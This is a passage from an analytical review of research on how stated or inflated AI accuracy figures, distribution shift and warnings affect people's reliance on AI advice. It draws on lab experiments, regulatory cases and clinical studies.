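Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) made this three-way comparison in the warehouse study mentioned earlier, *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, with automation that was 75% reliable. Participants did two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

At first, each group expected the reliability it had been told. After the first day, the estimates of people told 90% no longer differed from the true figure, but people told 60% underestimated the automation's reliability until the end of both experiments. The groups still differed little in how much they used the automation, and use generally stayed level or increased with experience. The inflated claim therefore had little lasting effect on behaviour in either direction.

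Even participants who had been told the correct figure of 75% ended up underestimating the system, so something about the experience seems to have lowered everyone's estimates. The 15-point exaggeration may have offset this, so the result does not show that exaggeration gives people a more accurate view.

Mayer and colleagues had earlier used a similar task to study shorter periods. Participants had to send off each delivery truck once it was full. A system alerted them when it classified a truck as full, and they could look inside to check, but doing so interrupted their other task. For the first three blocks, each with 40 trucks and lasting about 20 minutes, the system was 90% reliable, so it made about four errors per block.

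Participants read one of three descriptions of the system instead of a percentage. The inflated description presented it as a proven product that would make no errors. The understated one presented it as an untested prototype that would perform poorly. The fair one presented it as very reliable but capable of errors, and explained what those errors could be.

The researchers measured how much participants relied on the system instead of checking for themselves. Among the 60 younger adults, reliance in the first block was 58% after the inflated description, 40.5% after the understated one and 35% after the fair one. The inflated description therefore increased reliance for about 20 minutes, even though the system's errors contradicted it.

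For the next two blocks, the researchers analysed responses to alerts separately. The table shows how much more often the younger adults who had read the inflated description acted on an alert than the other two groups did. (The first-block averages printed in the paper don't match the gaps it reports, but those gaps fit its overall dependence scores.)

| Block | Compared with the fair description | Compared with the understated description |
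|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 points | 16 points |
| 2 | 7.5 points | 15.5 points |
| 3 | 4 points | 10.5 points |

Mayer and colleagues conclude that the effects of expectations disappear with experience, since the groups no longer differed significantly after the first block. That fits the comparison with the fair description, but the gap between the groups given the inflated and understated descriptions hardly changed in the second block. With only 20 people per group, each gap in the later blocks has a standard error of about ten points, so the study could have missed a lasting effect. Still, the group given the inflated description never fell below the group given the fair one on this measure, as would be expected if disappointment had become the stronger influence.

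An advantage that mostly fades within an hour would be hard to detect over several days, which may explain why Barg-Walkow and Rogers found so little difference in use.

The 60 older adults responded differently. In the first block, their dependence scores were only five points apart under the inflated and understated descriptions, but 21 points higher under the inflated description than under the fair one. Only the fair description explained what kinds of errors to expect, which may have made people more cautious than being told the system was an untested prototype.

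### An email assistant that was right half the time

The best evidence for disappointment concerns people's attitudes. Kocielnik and colleagues studied an assistant that highlighted requests for meetings in emails. In a pretest, people expected it to be about 75% accurate, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50%. Most people's own expectations were too high, even though nobody had read an inflated claim.

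In the first experiment, with 116 people after exclusions, some saw a dial and a sentence that correctly gave the assistant's accuracy as 50%. They then expected about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% among people who had not seen the dial. They may have still expected more than 50% because they had just tried the assistant on four emails and formed a better impression of it.

In the second experiment, participants handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right on ten emails, or 50%. One missed eight meeting requests and raised two false alarms, and the other missed two requests and raised eight false alarms. Participants rated the version with more missed requests as 58% accurate and the version with more false alarms as 71% accurate. A false alarm was easy to ignore, but participants had to schedule the meeting by hand when the assistant missed a request.

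Preparing people for errors helped only with the version of the assistant that missed requests. After use, willingness to accept that version averaged 4.56 on a seven-point scale among people who had no preparation and 5.23 among people who had seen the accuracy dial, an explanation with examples, or a slider for adjusting the assistant (p < 0.05). The evidence for the dial alone was weaker. Acceptance fell by 0.29 points from before to after use among the 16 people who saw the dial and by 0.81 among the 23 who had no preparation, but this difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p < 0.1).

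The version with more false alarms came close to what people expected, although half of its decisions were wrong. Preparing people beforehand made no significant difference to their acceptance of it. Disappointment therefore seems to depend on the errors people notice or have to fix. If a product's mistakes were easy to overlook, a company could exaggerate its accuracy with little risk of disappointing anyone.

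These results don't show that disappointed people rely on an AI less. Prepared and unprepared participants did not differ significantly in how accurately or quickly they handled the emails, and the researchers did not measure how often people followed the highlights. Also, no one had made the participants a false promise about the AI, and people who discover that a seller has misled them might react more strongly than people whose own guess was too high.

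### How long an exaggeration can go unnoticed

If people rely too much on the AI until they notice its errors, they could do so for a long time. Suppose a careful user counts correct answers and rejects a claim of 90% accuracy only when a score that low would occur less than 5% of the time if the claim were true. To have an 80% chance of rejecting the claim, the user needs roughly 35 cases if the AI is really 75% accurate, and about 250 if it is 85% accurate. The user also has to know the correct answer in every case.

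High expectations of a system may make its errors harder to notice. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Chappell in which some people used a perfect system for a day before switching to one that was 90% reliable. They were less likely to catch its first failures than people who had never used the system.

People are also poor at detecting inflated confidence in individual answers. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants whose AI was overconfident recognised this. Their rate of over-reliance was 41%, compared with 28% among people whose AI reported its confidence correctly. Advice from the overconfident AI raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the other AI. Trust ratings did not differ significantly, so they would not have revealed the problem.

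An overall accuracy claim may be harder to check than the confidence stated for a single answer, because a user needs many cases to test it, whereas a single answer given with near-certainty can be obviously wrong.

### Claims that are too low

In several experiments, understated claims had longer-lasting effects than inflated ones. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that people told that a system was 60% accurate underestimated its accuracy for up to four days. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, a claim of 60% accuracy still made people less likely to switch to the AI's advice after they saw it score 95%, but a claim of 90% hardly increased switching after they saw it score 55%.

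People may already expect so much of automated systems that exaggeration can't add much. In another of Mayer and colleagues' studies, 53 students expected automated systems in general to work as intended about 89% of the time. An inflated description of one system raised expectations by five percentage points, to 95%, while an understated description lowered them by about 16 points, to 72%.

People may also correct an overestimate of the AI's accuracy faster than an underestimate. An error stands out to someone who expected none, but a correct answer from a supposedly weak AI could be luck. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that one error lowers trust much more than one correct answer raises it.

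Whether a low claim causes lasting under-reliance is less clear. The differences in switching come from the 20 cases after a single summary score. Over several days, people's estimates stayed clearly too low, but their use of the automation did not. Participants also had to keep working with the system, whereas people outside the laboratory who read a discouraging figure may never try the AI and so never find out that it is better than they thought.

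### Accuracy claims that US authorities have disputed

US authorities have acted against companies whose accuracy claims they considered inflated. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool to be 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

According to the FTC complaint, the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain-language text. Workado had not built the model or tested it on that kind of text, and relied on results its developers had published online. The case therefore involves distribution shift as well as exaggeration.

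The final order followed on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. It prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its AI-detection products work unless it has reliable evidence, and requires the company to email customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's analysis, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). The order is due to run for 20 years.

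Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals generative AI that summarised patients' records, made a much more extreme claim, advertising a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false or misleading statement generated by an AI.) In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the company's accuracy metrics "likely inaccurate", but did not give a measured rate. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a settlement, the company agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and ensure that hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. The settlement involved no payment, according to the law firm Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024).

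Hospital staff could hardly have checked such a claim through experience. If the rate is counted per summary and the true rate were ten times higher, or one in 10,000, a doctor who read 5,000 summaries a year would come across a severe error about once every two years. If a formal test found no severe errors in *N* summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so supporting the claim would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors.

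The Workado case is good evidence that companies sometimes overstate accuracy, although a settlement doesn't prove every allegation. The Pieces case shows only that an official disputed a claim. Neither case shows whether customers relied on the products too much or stopped using them after noticing mistakes.

### Correcting an inflated figure

Both settlements require the company to give its customers better information. None of the experiments above tested this remedy by replacing a false accuracy figure with the true one. Such a test would need one group that is told the AI is 90% accurate and later given a correction to 75%, and another that is told 75% from the start. If the correction works fully, the two groups should then rely on the AI equally.

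The closest evidence comes from people who overestimated an AI's accuracy without having been told a false figure. In the lie-detection trial by Bhattacharya and colleagues, people who learned the weakest AI's true accuracy before their final guess were protected from the harm its advice otherwise did. A true figure can prevent over-reliance if people see it before they decide. But these participants had no earlier figure to forget and no reason to distrust the people correcting them.

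People who learn that a seller exaggerated may not believe its new figure either. In the simple model, they would then give the corrected figure the weight of fewer earlier cases than they would have given an honest figure at the start. A correction from an independent tester or a regulator should avoid some of this problem.

A correction also matters less to people who have seen many times whether the AI was right, because they give the claim little weight when they estimate its accuracy. Users of an AI-text detector rarely find out who wrote a text, so they may lack this experience even after years of use, and the correction could matter as much to them as to a new customer.

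## When the stated accuracy no longer holds because the cases have changed

A developer's honest accuracy figure can later mislead readers, because an unchanged AI can become less accurate when the cases it handles differ from those it was tested on (distribution shift).

### The same AI on a different mix of cases

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If a share *r* of all cases is rare, its overall accuracy is

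0.95(1 − *r*) + 0.60*r* = 0.95 − 0.35*r*.

A developer whose test set contains 10% rare cases would correctly report 91.5% accuracy. The same AI would be 77.5% accurate at a specialist clinic where half the cases are rare.

The table shows what this means for a user who is right on 80% of both kinds of case without help.

| Share of rare cases | Always following the AI | Never following it | Following it on common cases only |
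|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 80% | 93.5% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 80% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 80% | 87.5% |

Once more than about 43% of the cases are rare, this user does better by ignoring the AI than by always following it. They couldn't tell this from the 91.5% figure, but with separate accuracy figures for common and rare cases, they could have worked out the new overall accuracy.

### Covariate shift and other changes

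Groh (2022) notes that models that are accurate on benchmark data often fail on the data they are applied to, and lists three kinds of distribution shift. In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases, P(*X*), changes, but the relation between a case and its correct answer, P(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. Here *X* is the information about a case and *Y* is the correct answer. The clinic with more rare cases is an example.

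In *prior probability shift*, the proportion of cases with each correct answer changes, as when fake hotel reviews grow from a tenth of all reviews to half. In *concept shift*, the same information comes to indicate a different answer. If people who write fake reviews learn to imitate real guests, wording that used to indicate a genuine review no longer does. Separate accuracy figures for each type of case would then be outdated too.

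*Covariate shift* is the easiest kind of change to catch early because, as *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) points out, it is the only kind that anyone can identify without the correct answers. A hospital can see that its patients are getting older before it knows any of their diagnoses, but it needs those diagnoses to see that a symptom has become a less reliable sign of disease. The paper proposes a test that trains extra classifiers, which may reject a case instead of answering. An unusual pattern of rejections on new data is a sign that the shift may be harmful.

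Users may not notice a change that affects a model's accuracy. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner and which technician had produced the X-ray. Buying new scanners could therefore change the model's accuracy even if the hospital's patients stayed the same. The supplement recommends that hospitals regularly check for such changes with the developer and give frontline staff a way to report any they suspect.

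### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, created a shift by leaving some kinds of case out of an AI's training data. In three tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and, from a short online biography, which of five professions a person had.

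The researchers trained the AI for the release task only on defendants aged 25 or over, and the AI for the reoffending task only on those aged 26 or over. They trained the biography AI only on texts of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the unfamiliar cases.

Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, in six groups of 216. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Three groups saw the AI's prediction and an explanation with each case, two saw them only during practice, and the last group never had help from the AI. The table compares that group with the AI.

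| Task | AI, familiar cases | People, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases | People, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

The AI's accuracy fell in all three tasks. People also did worse on the younger defendants, but their accuracy fell by less than the AI's, and they did better on the short biographies. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI would be right in 58% of disagreements about releasing older defendants and 49% of disagreements about releasing younger ones. Participants therefore had good reason to follow the AI less when judging younger defendants.

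In the two court tasks, people's agreement with the AI was about ten percentage points lower on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that its predictions were more likely to be wrong. But agreement also fell significantly in the group that never saw the AI's predictions and so couldn't have been reacting to them. Their own judgments matched the AI's less often for younger defendants. In the reoffending task, agreement did not fall significantly in two of the three groups that saw the advice.

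A better test would compare how much the advice raises agreement on each kind of case. The release task allows part of this comparison. When the AI was wrong about a younger defendant, people who saw its prediction agreed with it significantly more often than people who had no help. So participants still followed some of its bad advice on cases where it did little better than chance, whether or not they had noticed the drop in accuracy.

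In the biography task, by contrast, agreement was usually higher on the unfamiliar texts, though by less than four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the AI when a text was too short for them to be confident.

### Relying more on unfamiliar cases

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which people relied on a model more under covariate shift, when the data differed from its training data. People may also find such cases hard, and so want help most on the cases where the AI is least able to help.

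This isn't always a mistake, because whom to trust in a disagreement depends on how far each side's accuracy has fallen. Suppose the AI drops from 90% to 75% on unfamiliar cases and the person drops from 80% to 55%. If their errors are independent, the AI was right in 69% of disagreements before and is right in 71% now. The person should follow it at least as readily as before, even though it has become much less accurate. In the release task, by contrast, the AI's accuracy fell further than people's did, so heavier reliance would have been an error.

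Chiang and Yin also tested two remedies for over-reliance under covariate shift. Making people aware that a model may perform differently on different data reduced their over-reliance, but showing them charts of the data distributions and the model's performance did not seem to help. The simple warning may have been more useful because people could act on it without having to interpret a chart.

### Learning an AI's limits by debugging it

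People might cope better with a change in the cases if they had already studied the AI's mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants completed two blocks of ten reviews in the three-step advice task and never saw an accuracy figure. The AI was right on eight reviews in each block and highlighted the words that had influenced its answer.

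Between the blocks, 177 of the participants "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. They corrected its highlights, said whether its answer was right, and then saw the correct answer and the highlights they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. The AI was right on only four of the eight. He and colleagues chose this rate to encourage participants to be critical and to avoid revealing how accurate the AI was in the main task.

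The debugging did not make reliance more appropriate.

| Measure | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Switch fraction | 34% | 28% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

After debugging, people followed the AI less but did not get better at catching its mistakes. Before debugging, they switched to correct advice in 38% of opportunities and to wrong advice in 36%, so they could barely tell the two apart. Afterwards, the rates were 30% and 39%. The 39% is imprecise because the AI gave each person only two wrong answers per block.

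The fall in switching explains only part of the lost accuracy. If people had switched blindly, going from 34% to 28% would have lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point, but it fell by four. The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people rely on it less. But the changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the debugging groups and the group that did no debugging, so tiredness may have caused some of the decline.

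Participants also underestimated the AI's initial accuracy, which made it harder to learn its limits. Across all groups, they estimated that it had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when the true number was eight. Practice on a set where the AI was right only half the time could hardly correct that. To prepare people for a shift, developers would probably need to show them both the familiar cases, with the AI's true success rate, and the unfamiliar ones.

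### Warning people about unusual cases

A system can also warn people when they need to be careful. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, accepted by a journal by July 2025, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. Some cases were outliers, meaning they were not representative of the AI's training data.

Ordinary cases and outliers need different corrections. Suppose an AI's predictions are 2 units too high on ordinary cases and 20 too high on outliers. Someone who sees only one kind of case can learn the right correction, but someone who sees both and always subtracts 11 will be off by 9 on every case.

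Participants who saw a mixture of ordinary cases and outliers ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced that distance by 35% on average, an "endorsement" on ordinary cases reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. If the two experiments are comparable, people shown both messages would still be about 24% to 41% further off than people who saw only one kind of case.

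These messages made people rely on the AI less and also helped them treat the two kinds of case differently, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. In a third experiment, the messages also worked when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) gave the results of models for conditions such as skin cancer and Parkinson's disease a confidence score based on how far each case lay from the training data. In the user study, the score helped people trust high-scoring results and disregard low-scoring ones.

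Warnings of this kind can miss a change in how common each type of case is. In the clinic example, the AI may have trained on plenty of rare cases and still be right on only 60% of them. If those cases become more common, overall accuracy can fall to 77.5% without triggering a warning, because the individual cases need not be outliers. Detecting the change requires comparing whole batches of cases with the test set.

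### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Epic, which makes medical records software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

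They measured the *area under the curve*, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan.

At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of these involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

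Besides the change of patients, the gap may also have arisen because Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from how Epic had in development, and counted only scores from before sepsis began. An accuracy figure depends on the cases, on what counts as a correct answer, and on when the AI has to give it. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it, which implies that Epic did not mean its figures to apply everywhere unchanged.

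In 2022, the medical news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and started advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the original version did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Doctors who order a blood culture often already suspect an infection, so much of the model's apparent accuracy came from cases where it had little to add.

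The case shows how far a developer's accuracy figure can be from a hospital's results. Wong and colleagues evaluated the scores but did not test whether the published figures had led clinicians to rely on the alerts.

### A chatbot tested alone and a chatbot in use

Chatbot users can change the cases because they write the questions. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to say what condition might be responsible and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

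| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. In the conversations, users often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always take up its correct suggestions.

Users who left out details caused a distribution shift, because the models had been tested on complete descriptions. Not following a correct suggestion is a problem of reliance, and it would remain even if the model were as accurate in conversation as in the test. Users therefore couldn't tell from the 94.9% figure how often the chatbot would be right when they questioned it, or how often they would be right afterwards. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, so the gap could be quite different today, but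 testing a model alone still can't measure it.

### Correcting an outdated figure by observation

If people learned the correct answer after every case, they could eventually replace an outdated figure with their own record. The careful user from the previous section rejects a figure only when chance would rarely produce such a low score. To have an 80% chance of rejecting the 91.5% figure, this user would need roughly 35 cases if half of them are rare, and about 120 if 30% are rare.

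A long good record can delay people's discovery that an AI has become less accurate. An AI that scored 91.5% over 200 cases and then 77.5% over the next 50 still has an overall record of almost 89%. Counting only the last 50 cases would show the drop, but a score on 50 cases has a typical error of about six points. People who ignore old cases notice changes sooner but are more often misled by chance. Holland and Neyedli found in experiments that people's trust may not follow a gradual decline in accuracy, even when they see every correct answer.

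Feedback is often much slower than in the laboratory. A court that uses an AI to predict reoffending within two years has to wait the full two years to learn whether the prediction was right for a defendant who doesn't reoffend. If it hears 20 such cases a month, it will decide about 480 more before the results of the first month's cases are complete. Rare feedback lengthens the delay, because someone who learns the answer in a random tenth of cases would need about 350 cases to collect the 35 results in the example.

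The outcomes that people do learn may also be unrepresentative. Liu and colleagues could include only defendants whom courts had released before trial, because nobody knows whether the others would have broken the terms of release. If a court detains everyone the AI rates as risky, it will never discover which of those predictions were wrong. The AI could start to greatly overestimate the risk posed by young defendants, and the court could still measure its accuracy only on the defendants it rated as safe. Lenders face the same problem with applicants they reject.

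Lu and Yin found that people who get no feedback tend to judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. This can reveal a drop in accuracy, but slowly. If the user in the example is right on 80% of cases and their errors are independent of the AI's, the fall in the AI's accuracy from 91.5% to 77.5% lowers agreement only from 75% to 67%. The user would need about 175 cases to notice the drop as reliably as someone with feedback would in 35. If the new cases are also harder for the user, agreement may fall for that reason alone.

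Users can sometimes detect a shift much faster by counting rare cases than by checking whether the AI was right. If a tenth of a user's cases are rare, as in the test set, at least four of their first ten will be rare only about 1% of the time. If half are rare, this will happen about 83% of the time. Ten cases can therefore reveal a shift that would take about 35 cases to detect with feedback, even if the user never learns the correct answers. For this to work, the user must be able to recognise a rare case, and the developer must have published how common such cases were in the test set and how accurate the AI was on them.

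## Whether the findings carry over to experts, long use and chatbots

Most experiments have used paid online workers, who answered a few dozen questions in one sitting and had no special knowledge of the subject. Doctors who use a diagnostic AI know much more about their cases, and people who use a tool every day see far more of its results. Chatbot users rarely get an accuracy figure, only a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes.

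### What a stated accuracy is worth to an expert

Knowing a model's accuracy can be more useful to an expert than to a layperson, although Yin and colleagues suggested that experts might care less about it. The table applies the earlier formula for disagreements, which assumes independent errors, to an expert who answers 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly.

| AI's accuracy | Chance that the AI is right when it disagrees with the expert |
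|---|---|
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% |

A layperson who is right 60% of the time should follow any of these AIs when they disagree, so knowing the AI's accuracy wouldn't change what they do. The expert should overrule an AI that is right 70% or 80% of the time and follow one that is right 90% or 95% of the time, unless something about the case suggests otherwise. An expert who misjudges the AI's accuracy could easily do the opposite.

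### Doctors who saw information about a model's quality

Few experiments appear to have randomly assigned professionals to different stated accuracies. A related study, *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024), had 32 physicians choose between two treatments for 12 versions of a patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A simulated clinical trial always favoured the same treatment, while a simulated AI model made a separate prediction for each patient and sometimes contradicted the trial. The physicians saw the trial results, the model's predictions and information about the model's quality in stages, and chose a treatment at each stage.

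When the model contradicted the trial, most physicians moved towards the treatment the model supported, often before they had seen any information about how it was trained or validated. They rated the model as more reliable after seeing that information, but largely could not describe the validation they had just read about. Like the hotel-review participants, they may have responded more to the presence of evidence about accuracy than to its content. Their ratings might also have risen because they had spent longer with the model.

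Hussain and colleagues see a tendency to over-rely on the model. That is possible, but in eight of the 12 versions the patient would not have qualified for the trial, so a doctor could reasonably give more weight to a prediction for that particular patient than to a trial of different people.

Some doctors want more than a single percentage. In interviews and group discussions for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of an AI that sorts chest X-rays, one doctor wanted to know the tool's sensitivity (the share of abnormal X-rays it flags), its specificity (the share of normal ones it clears) and the standard the testers used to judge its answers. Another said that a briefing on the tool's high sensitivity reassured her when it reported an X-ray as normal. Her reasoning was sound, because a highly sensitive tool misses few abnormal X-rays. These remarks suggest that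 doctors can use accuracy figures sensibly, but don't show how often the figures changed a decision.

Prompting doctors to think about their trust has not clearly helped. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* compared ten physicians who went through a trust-calibration step with ten who didn't. The first group diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly and the second 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few physicians, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

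### Experienced doctors also follow wrong advice

Other experiments show how far experts follow an AI when they don't know its error rate. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI bias may impair accuracy* describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The AI's suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, and the researchers then introduced incorrect ones. The incorrect suggestions misled even highly experienced radiologists, though less than their junior colleagues, according to the lead author's comments in Inside Precision Medicine. The correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the AI, but the experiment can't show how much, because all of them saw correct suggestions first.

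*Do as AI say* tested whether physicians respond differently to advice when they are told it comes from an AI. Human experts wrote all the advice on a set of chest X-rays, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse regardless of the label, even among the radiologists.

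General training may not be enough protection either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

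Adding an accuracy figure to such experiments would be hard, because researchers often use test sets with a disproportionate number of AI errors. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study of a commercial AI tool. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists' sensitivity was 32% higher without the AI than with it. The set had 60 cases, and the breakdown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* implies that the AI was right on only 32 of them, or 53%. The tool is presumably much more accurate in ordinary use, so an honest figure from its manufacturer would have badly misled the radiologists in this study.

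In real screening, radiologists may also rely on an AI too little. In a trial with 54,991 women, radiologists worked alongside AI software and discussed flagged mammograms before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, they recalled 4.6% of women when the AI had flagged the mammogram, 14.2% when one radiologist had, and 57.2% when two radiologists had.

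A lower recall rate could simply mean that the AI raised more false alarms. But AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's researchers were concerned that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when it was wrong and too seldom when it was right. If they are right, an overall figure that made radiologists follow the AI more would have fixed one of these problems and worsened the other.

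### A week with an earnings estimate

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied longer use with people who drive for apps such as Uber and DoorDash. A tool recommended when each driver should work and estimated how much they would earn, using the average past earnings for that city, weekday and hour. Drivers used it for seven days within two weeks. Of the 51 who started, 33 finished.

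The drivers never saw an accuracy figure, but they could check the estimate itself against their earnings at the end of the day. They also had their own money at stake, unlike participants who read a score on a screen.

The researchers randomly assigned the drivers to four versions of the tool. One gave an average for the week and another an average for each day. A third gave a range for the week, from a pessimistic to an optimistic estimate. The fourth gave the same range with more cautious wording, describing what drivers earned "on average" instead of what "you will earn". The table shows trust on a five-point scale.

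| Version | Trust before the first day | Trust after the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.59 |
| Daily average | 3.63 | 3.27 |
| Weekly range | 4.18 | 3.52 |
| Weekly range, cautious wording | 3.37 | 3.21 |

(The two columns come from different questions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The second column also adjusts for how drivers' first day went.)

At first, drivers trusted the plain range significantly more than the weekly average (p = 0.028) or the cautiously worded range (p = 0.037). By the end, trust did not differ significantly between any two versions. This fits the idea that first impressions fade with experience, but the evidence is weak because each version had only about 13 drivers at the start, and neither initial difference would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons.

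Drivers also trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it had estimated. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference was 0.42 points on the first day and shrank by 0.12 points a day, so it would have disappeared by the fourth or fifth day. A single result apparently mattered less as drivers gained experience, as it would if they were keeping a running average.

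Chen and colleagues describe this as an effect of perceived accuracy, but they counted an estimate as accurate whenever earnings matched or exceeded it, even if a driver earned twice the estimate. The result is therefore at least as much about disappointment at earning less than estimated as about accuracy.

Drivers' plans to rely on the tool also varied with each day's results. Chen and colleagues recorded whether drivers planned to use the tool at least as much the next day, and counted anyone who didn't complete the next day's survey as relying on it less. Among drivers with the same level of trust, the share planning at least as much use was 21 percentage points higher on days when earnings matched or beat the estimate (p = 0.003). Trust had no significant effect on these plans. In daily use, as in the laboratory, people's willingness to rely on a tool can change for reasons that a trust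 rating doesn't capture.

The first day may have had a lasting effect, though the study couldn't confirm it. Final trust averaged 3.85 among drivers whose first day matched or beat the estimate and 3.36 among the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.132). Three of the seven drivers interviewed said that the first day or two had affected their willingness to follow the schedule for the rest of the study.

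Three interviewed drivers treated the estimates as goals. Someone who works harder to reach an estimate makes it more accurate, so a person's reliance on a tool can change the record by which they judge it. This complication doesn't arise in most laboratory tasks. Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they focused on the optimistic end to some extent, so giving a range instead of a single number doesn't guarantee that people will take in the uncertainty.

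### What a percentage would mean for a chatbot

A chatbot has no single accuracy rate, because people use it for everything from spelling to medical questions. Its developer would also have to decide whether to count errors by statement or by answer. Suppose that each factual statement a chatbot makes has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. About 18% of answers with ten statements will then contain at least one error, as will 45% of answers with 30 statements. The developer could truthfully report either that 98% of the chatbot's statements are correct or that almost half of its long answers contain an error.

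People also find it hard to learn a chatbot's accuracy from experience, because its hallucinations often sound as fluent as its correct answers. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust in chatbots, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported a significant loss first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. One participant's reliance varied too much between tasks for a single trust rating or accuracy figure to describe it. They said they would never trust ChatGPT on an important question in an unfamiliar field but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases.

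### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

ChatGPT has shown users a short warning that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information, without giving a percentage for its accuracy. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning with 186 medical students. In each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, then read advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the one they had not chosen. They changed their answer 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it.

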